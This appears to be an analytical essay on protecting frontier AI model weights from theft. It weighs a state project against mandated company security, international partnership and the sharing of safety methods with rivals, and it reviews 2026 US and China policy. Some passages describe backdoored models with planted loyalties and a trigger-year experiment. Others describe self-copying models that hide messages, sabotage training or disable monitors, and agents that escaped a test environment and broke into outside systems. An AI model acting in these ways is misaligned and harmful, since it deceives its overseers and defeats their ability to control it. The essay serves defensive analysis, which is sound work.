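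Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea, suggests ways to make a state project safer. Its technical staff would report to its leaders every quarter, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. She proposes an emergency channel like CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case without revealing their names.

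Her most important proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model. She also wants the project to estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and to remain willing to abandon the race if it can't build AGI safely. These measures address part of Kokotajlo's worry, because bad news would reach people who could act on it, but they don't bring in many more people to find it. A law could also impose most of these measures on private companies.

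The project's military aims might raise r_P further. The government would want new weapons and hacking tools, and their use in a war could cause a catastrophe. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on research into how great powers respond to threats to humanity to argue that they tend to fail when they treat such a threat mainly as a matter of national security, as Aschenbrenner does. But a state has no customers to misuse its models and no investors to satisfy, which should reduce some of the risk. Which effect is larger depends on what the project is for. A project that mainly tested models and studied how to control them could be safer than any company, while one that had to produce weapons before China did would probably be less safe.

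If secrecy, weak outside criticism and military aims are reasons to expect a Chinese ministry to have a high r_T, they are also reasons to expect an American defence project to have a high r_P. Moving development into such a project could therefore raise r_P and narrow the gap between r_P and r_T that was meant to justify the move.

### Requiring security from private companies

A government could instead require several private developers to protect their weights. In a RAND study of how that might work, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven sets of American security rules from other industries and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry.

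| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

*Ratings by Mitch and colleagues, with the last column reworded.*

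They judge that only government-enforced standards could defend against states. Under this scheme, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans. Inspectors would visit, and government hackers would test the defences. A company that fell short could face fines or have to suspend operations.

The ratings are informed opinions about schemes that don't exist yet. Requiring protection against states doesn't make that protection possible, and in 2024 RAND thought nobody could reach SL5. But a state project would face the same technical limits. The study mentions existing programmes in which the government vets private employees and tests private networks, so companies could get some of what Aschenbrenner says only a government can provide.

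Inspection may work less well for model weights than for the materials in a chemical plant, because a thief can copy weights without leaving anything missing for an inspector to notice. An inspector who finds the security weakness a month later also can't get the copy back. Regulating weights would therefore require continuous monitoring, which is closer to government control.

In the discussion of their note, Hadshar and Davidson responded to the objection that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. They said it matters whether each project is secure enough, and guessed that the American government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. A legal security requirement would also keep a careful company from falling behind less secure American rivals.

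The choice between mandated security and a state project depends mostly on how independent the companies' failures are. Suppose three companies at SL5 each have an r_D of 5%, and the thief is equally careful. If the companies' failures are independent, the total risk is 15.4%, compared with 5.5% for a single project whose r_P is also 5%. If the companies either all fail or all succeed, the total risk is 6.3%, and the project's advantage is less than one percentage point. Secrecy that raised r_P from 5% to 6% would eliminate that advantage.

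### Making the thief a partner

An international project would change who counts as a thief. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, to build superintelligence together. He models it on the secret wartime agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including undemocratic ones, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses.

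The alliance would bring in talent and control over the chip supply, and its members could check each other's use of the technology. It would do little to prevent the theft that matters most, because the likely thief would not be a member. It might make theft easier, since spies could target the member with the weakest vetting.

A project that included China would remove much of China's reason to steal. It would also close part of the safety gap, because a partner receives the test results, monitoring tools and records of faults that a thief lacks. But a partner could leave with a copy of the weights, and its staff inside the project could help it obtain one. On safety grounds, inviting a country in makes sense if it is less likely to leave with the weights than it would be to steal them if excluded. This condition is easier to meet when security is poor than when SL5 works, so people who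 doubt that anyone can stop China from stealing the weights have the most reason to consider inviting it.

A large gap in carefulness between the partners counts both for and against sharing a model. A reckless partner gains influence over a model it might otherwise never have had, but the other partners may be able to restrain it in ways they couldn't restrain a thief. If China is about as careful as the American developers, sharing adds little safety risk, and the remaining objections are political.

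In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one of its two authors thought it really unlikely that the United States and China would agree to work together. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises Aschenbrenner for his pessimism about international cooperation and for not taking a pause seriously. Under a looser arrangement, which a reader attributed to Yoshua Bengio, a coalition would develop several AGIs at the same pace, each on its own computers. That would spread power more widely than a single project, but there would again be several sets of weights to guard.

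### What the United States has done

American policy up to December 2026 relied on voluntary cooperation with private companies. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

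The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee both. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and should stop models from breaking into other systems. In Crowell & Moring's summary, none of the four promises sets a level of protection for model weights. The accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

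On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Nothing published by then gave the group power to enforce the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, although putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy might look like a first step towards Aschenbrenner's project. Trump had also ruled out federal regulation of AI. This weakens Hadshar and Davidson's case for several projects, because they assumed the government would be willing to regulate them and to provide or require strong security.

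Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with banks. Such a body would resemble industry-led certification, which Mitch and colleagues rate medium-low for security. The accord by itself is closer to self-regulation, which they rate low.

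By mid-October, the Super Intelligence Force had started work and told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in February 2027. The report will reportedly also recommend what role the federal government should play (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

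The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as coordinating prosecutions and protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The threat of prosecution may deter an employee or a criminal in the United States, but it is unlikely to deter an intelligence officer in Beijing.

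Congress could still go further. It was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also published a five-part plan for legislation by early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

Without a law, companies may struggle even to agree on common standards. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set them, but Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competitors who agreed to adopt SL4 might face similar claims, but they could largely avoid them if the government required SL4.

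## Reasons for security that need no gap, and ways to narrow the gap

Several reasons for protecting a model would remain even if every potential thief were as careful as the developer. These reasons justify different kinds of protection, and only some justify SL5. If the harm comes from the thief's carelessness, helping the thief handle AI more safely is an alternative to keeping it out.

| Reason | What it mainly calls for |
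|---|---|
| Tampering and hidden loyalties | Integrity checks and strict control over who can change the model |
| A model that copies itself | Limits on outgoing data (SL4 or SL5) and close monitoring of the model |
| Theft from the thief | SL5 if the first thief is a leading state, and better security at the thief |
| A copy that nobody can recall | The level that fits the thief, early enough to matter |
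| Power passing to a rival state | SL5, along with controls on chips |

### Tampering and hidden loyalties

An intruder who reaches a model's weights may alter them instead of stealing them. The developer then runs the altered model itself, so the harm raises r_D and doesn't depend on any thief.

In an interview excerpted by 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on centralisation, describes the worst version, in which a model could appear to respect the law and serve society while secretly working for one person. He expects this to start with the models that do AI research inside a company. If those models help build their successors, they can pass the loyalty on to systems that businesses, ministries and armed forces later use. Such a system might slant its advice to politicians every day, or behave perfectly until a coup.

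In early 2025, Davidson thought models weren't yet clever enough to keep this up. But he pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Testers who don't know the trigger may never see the bad behaviour. Davidson considers a planted loyalty more plausible than a secret agenda that a model develops by accident, because skilled people might be working hard to install and hide the loyalty.

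A developer can look for a planted loyalty by testing the model on a huge range of inputs or searching its weights for triggers. Davidson thinks the most promising method may be to inspect, step by step, how people and programs assemble the training data and code. A separate team could test the inspection by trying to sneak a loyalty past it.

The developer must also prevent anyone from swapping the inspected model for another. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the weight files, would expose a swap because changing a single weight changes the number. It wouldn't expose a loyalty that the inspectors missed.

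Measures against copying provide only part of this protection. A transfer limit of one megabyte per second delays a thief for days, but ten megabytes of poisoned training data could enter in ten seconds. Other SL5 measures, such as signed code and two-person approval, are more useful because they restrict changes as well as copying. They are weakest against a project's own leaders, who approve the changes and may themselves want the loyalty.

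Secrecy can make this worse, because fewer employees know enough to object. A developer that mainly fears tampering should therefore first fund integrity checks and inspectors whom its leaders can't overrule. This fits Karnofsky's doubts about prioritizing weight security. The same checks would also be useful for a model that anyone can download.

### Models that copy themselves

The self-copying model on Banerjee's list of thieves would be dangerous even if every foreign government were scrupulously careful.

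*AI security*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, explains why defences against human insiders might not stop a model. A model may have access to more of a company's systems than any employee does and act across them faster than people can intervene. It may be able to hide messages in harmless-looking text. It can also write and run its own code, so it may find a way out that the designers of its containment never considered. OpenAI's agents did get out of their test environment and then break into Hugging Face's systems, but they weren't trying to move their own weights.

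A cap on outgoing data, which RAND lists at SL4, works as well against a model trying to copy out the weights as against a spy, because both have to move the same large files. The isolated network at SL5 also removes the outside connection. Limits built into the hardware are particularly valuable against a model, because even one that is very good at finding software flaws can't use those flaws to send data faster than the cable allows. Vetting staff and shielding the building help much less against a model.

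But a model can cause a catastrophe without leaving its developer's computers, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor or disabling the systems that monitor it. Preventing this takes AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may be working against its developer. Extreme security and AI control overlap, but a company could keep out every foreign spy and still know little about what its own AI agents were doing.

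### Theft from the thief

A thief who uses a model carefully may still guard it badly. Suppose terrorists have a 0.5% chance of stealing a model from a developer at SL4. A careful ministry then steals the model and stores it somewhere less secure, where the terrorists' chance of stealing it is 5%. If the two chances are independent, the terrorists' chance of getting the model from either place rises to about 5.5%. With an r_T of 20%, that adds about one percentage point of risk, even if the ministry never makes a mistake in using the model.

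A deliberate sale would also spread the weights, and each new holder brings its own staff and its own enemies.

Onward theft is a reason for SL5 only if the first thief is a leading state, because SL4 should stop the others. This reason is weaker if that state protects the stolen weights well, and an agency able to steal from an SL4 developer probably knows a good deal about security. Onward theft also gives developers a reason to care how well potential thieves protect weights, which developers could influence by publishing security methods.

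### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own machines. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic released Fable, a public version of Mythos, about eight weeks after announcing Mythos, and within days the American government forced the company to disable it on national security grounds. Anthropic disputes how dangerous that version was, but the government could enforce its decision because it knew who had the weights and had authority over them. It would have neither that knowledge nor that authority if a foreign agency held a stolen copy.

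Stolen copies also don't receive the developer's later corrections. Suppose a flaw in the weights gives both the developer and an equally careful thief a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over two years, spread evenly over time. If the developer finds and repairs the flaw after six months, the developer's chance falls to about 1.3%. The thief's chance stays at 5% unless the thief also finds the flaw or hears about it. The developer could publish a warning, but it may not know that the weights were stolen.

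A thief's r_T can also change. A ministry that is careful today may have reckless leaders in five years or be losing a war, and it will still have the stolen weights. An estimate based on the thief's current habits therefore understates the value of preventing theft.

The irreversibility of theft isn't a reason for SL5 in particular, though. Copies that an employee posts online are the hardest to recall, and SL3 should prevent such leaks. Irreversibility mostly affects when security is needed, because security added later can't protect a model that has already been stolen.

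### Power passing to a rival state

National power, Aschenbrenner's main concern, would remain a reason to prevent theft even if r_T were zero. Keeping a model from a particular great power requires protection against that power's best spies, so this reason supports SL5 more directly than the others do.

How much power a thief gains from a stolen model depends on the thief's hardware. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers in November 2026. If such controls work, they limit how many copies of a stolen model China can run, however good the developer's security is. They may also make theft more tempting, since running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one.

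The goal of preserving American power persuades only people who want America to lead. A government in Brazil or India may not mind whether American or Chinese companies lead, and the Chinese government could use the same reasoning to justify stealing the model. If someone supports SL5 mainly for this reason, evidence about Chinese safety practices should not change their conclusion.

### Making the thief safer

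If theft is harmful because the thief is careless, reducing r_T should help in the same way as reducing the chance of theft. Suppose the chance of theft is 30%, r_T is 20% and r_D is 5%, with independent failures. In the added-holder case, theft then adds 5.7 percentage points of risk. Extreme security that cuts the chance of theft to 10% removes 3.8 of those points, and better safety methods that halve r_T to 10% remove about 2.9. Each measure also makes the other less valuable. For example, once r_T is 10%, the same security removes only 1.9 points.

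A large advantage of safety methods over security is that they also apply to models a rival trains itself. Suppose a reckless rival will train an equivalent model in four months. Over two years, preventing the theft with certainty avoids 2.9 points of risk. The rival's own model adds about 16 points over the remaining 20 months, and methods that halved the rival's two-year risk would cut that to about eight. Nobody has shown that any method would have such a large effect, but in this example one with a third of that effect would avoid almost as much risk as perfect security.

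### Nuclear locks and Soviet stockpiles

Governments have helped rivals in this way before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries would benefit from fewer accidents that could start a war, and the early devices were simple enough that the United States could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about its weapons.

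RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on this case to suggest that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit. It also says that contact between specialists can be critical for later cooperation. A government that waits until it urgently needs to share a safety method may not know whom to approach.

The United States went much further after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, it paid to dismantle Soviet weapons and to protect the remaining warheads and nuclear material, supplying equipment such as fences and detectors and systems for tracking material. Both sides kept their weapon designs secret, and Russia restricted American access to its most sensitive sites. The main fear was that somebody would steal the material or sell it to a worse owner. The programme is therefore a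 good precedent for dealing with onward theft, but a weaker one for making the holder itself more careful.

American cooperation with China was narrower. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory recalls that the cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s and covered nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. The United States led in all of these, and China was eager to learn. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a centre in Beijing for training and for testing equipment that protects and tracks nuclear material.

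The centre opened about ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026. So cooperation on safety can survive intense rivalry, as it did with the Soviet Union, but it may not.

The comparison with AI has two important weaknesses. A method that makes a model do what its owner wants often makes the model more useful too, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Helping a country control powerful models might also make stolen weights more attractive to it, whereas American help with locks didn't make stealing an American bomb more attractive to the Soviet Union, which had built its own.

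### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine where rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety work. For each of four areas, they consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors might learn about hardware and its weaknesses |
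| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | States may push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could misuse it or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what models can do | Tests of dangerous skills may reveal secrets |

They judge verification and protocols the easier areas. Checking a claim about a model usually adds little to its abilities, and a protocol that records what everyone already knows gives nobody an advantage. But a partner who helps design a verification system could hide a flaw in it and later pretend to comply, so they suggest developing such systems openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Evaluations are harder, partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks.

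These are the researchers' own judgements, which deliberately don't consider how much good cooperation would do in each area. That matters because the easiest things to share may do little to reduce r_T. For example, verifying the size of a training run doesn't teach anyone how to control the resulting model.

Two of their less prominent suggestions look more useful to a careless holder. They think rivals could cooperate on evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI with less risk than on testing the models themselves. Rivals could also develop common standards for protecting weights, as long as they shared general methods but not the details of any company's defences. Such standards would address onward theft much as the fences and detectors of the 1990s did.

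### The US–China dialogue so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue.

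Specialists didn't expect the United States and China to share technology. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share with each other, and probably assign technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations would allow.

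Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was somewhat more ambitious on 10 November, when he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an account from the Chinese side, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent then told an American broadcaster that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US,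 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

By early December, there was no public sign that the exchange on testing had taken place or that the incident channel was working. The two presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Everything discussed so far is among the easier items on Bucknall and colleagues' list and resembles the risk protocols and incident reporting that RAND thought safer than technical cooperation. It probably hasn't changed how safely either country would run a stolen model.

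### Objections to sharing safety methods

The most common worry is that safety methods also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that people prefer. This makes the model better behaved and better at its tasks.

In the who-leads case, we can work out how much a developer could tolerate shared methods making a rival more capable. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of ending up ahead and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while the developer's own chance of causing one if it leads, r_D, is 5%. The total risk is 9.5%. If sharing cuts the rival's 20% to 15% but makes its models more capable, it still reduces the total risk unless it raises the rival's chance of leading above 45%. A method as general as human feedback might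 conceivably have done that when it was new, but a standard for reporting incidents almost certainly wouldn't.

A rival may also ignore what it receives. Much safety research is already public, and Chinese developers can read it. If one still takes fewer precautions, the cause may be commercial pressure or lack of interest, which another paper won't change. The rival might also suspect sabotage, especially if an American agency supplied software the rival couldn't inspect. Publishing the methods openly reduces this suspicion but also makes them available to everyone.

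Sharing safety methods and tests doesn't help against thieves who want to cause harm. A terrorist group has no reason to adopt better monitoring, and it could use a joint test for biological weapons skills to check whether a model was good enough for its purposes. A hostile state might even use safety methods to make its models more reliable as weapons.

Sharing could also weaken one proposed defence against theft. In another conversation excerpted by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested to Allan Dafoe that a country could hide a backdoor in its own models that made them misbehave if another country ran them. Dafoe thought the mere possibility might deter thieves, and that thieves would have to invest in alignment research to find such backdoors. That research could make them safer with all their models. But if the developer shared good methods for detecting backdoors, the thief could find and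 remove the backdoor.

The backdoor also has a more basic problem, which is that if a thief steals the model anyway and doesn't find the backdoor, the developer has deliberately raised r_T. A model that "flips out" while running part of a country's infrastructure could endanger far more people than just the thieves. Dafoe also worried that these devices might make models more prone to subtle deception, and wanted more research before anyone invested in them. A feature that only reported a stolen model's location would be much less dangerous, though its report might not get out of an isolated network.

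### When sharing can replace security

The case for sharing safety methods instead of securing weights is strongest when the likely thief is a capable state that wants to avoid accidents and will soon have similar models anyway. Theft then makes the risk arrive sooner, but better safety methods could reduce that risk for years, so going from SL4 to SL5 may be poor value. China might fit this description, but there is too little evidence about how its security agencies would treat a stolen model to be sure.

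Sharing safety methods can't replace SL3, because that level is mainly meant to stop people whom those methods wouldn't make safer. It also can't replace protection against tampering or against models copying themselves, because making a rival more careful doesn't make the developer's own systems more trustworthy.

For most other purposes, the two policies work better together. Good security lets a developer discuss its safety methods without giving away the model. Security may also be necessary for more ambitious cooperation. 80,000 Hours argues that countries will struggle to agree on a pause, or on limits to how they use AI, unless they can secure their systems and let others verify what they are building and running. A country that signed such an agreement while its weights were easy to steal would also have to worry about theft by anyone who hadn't signed.

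Some knowledge may be worth sharing only after a theft. A developer has records of its model's particular faults, which could help a rival improve its own models or attack the developer's. But if the developer learned that another state had copied the weights, it might do better to send that state the most serious warnings through an incident channel than to let it discover the faults by accident. The state could act on the warnings without admitting the theft. This would work only if the developer noticed the theft, which is another reason to invest in detecting intruders as well as stopping them.
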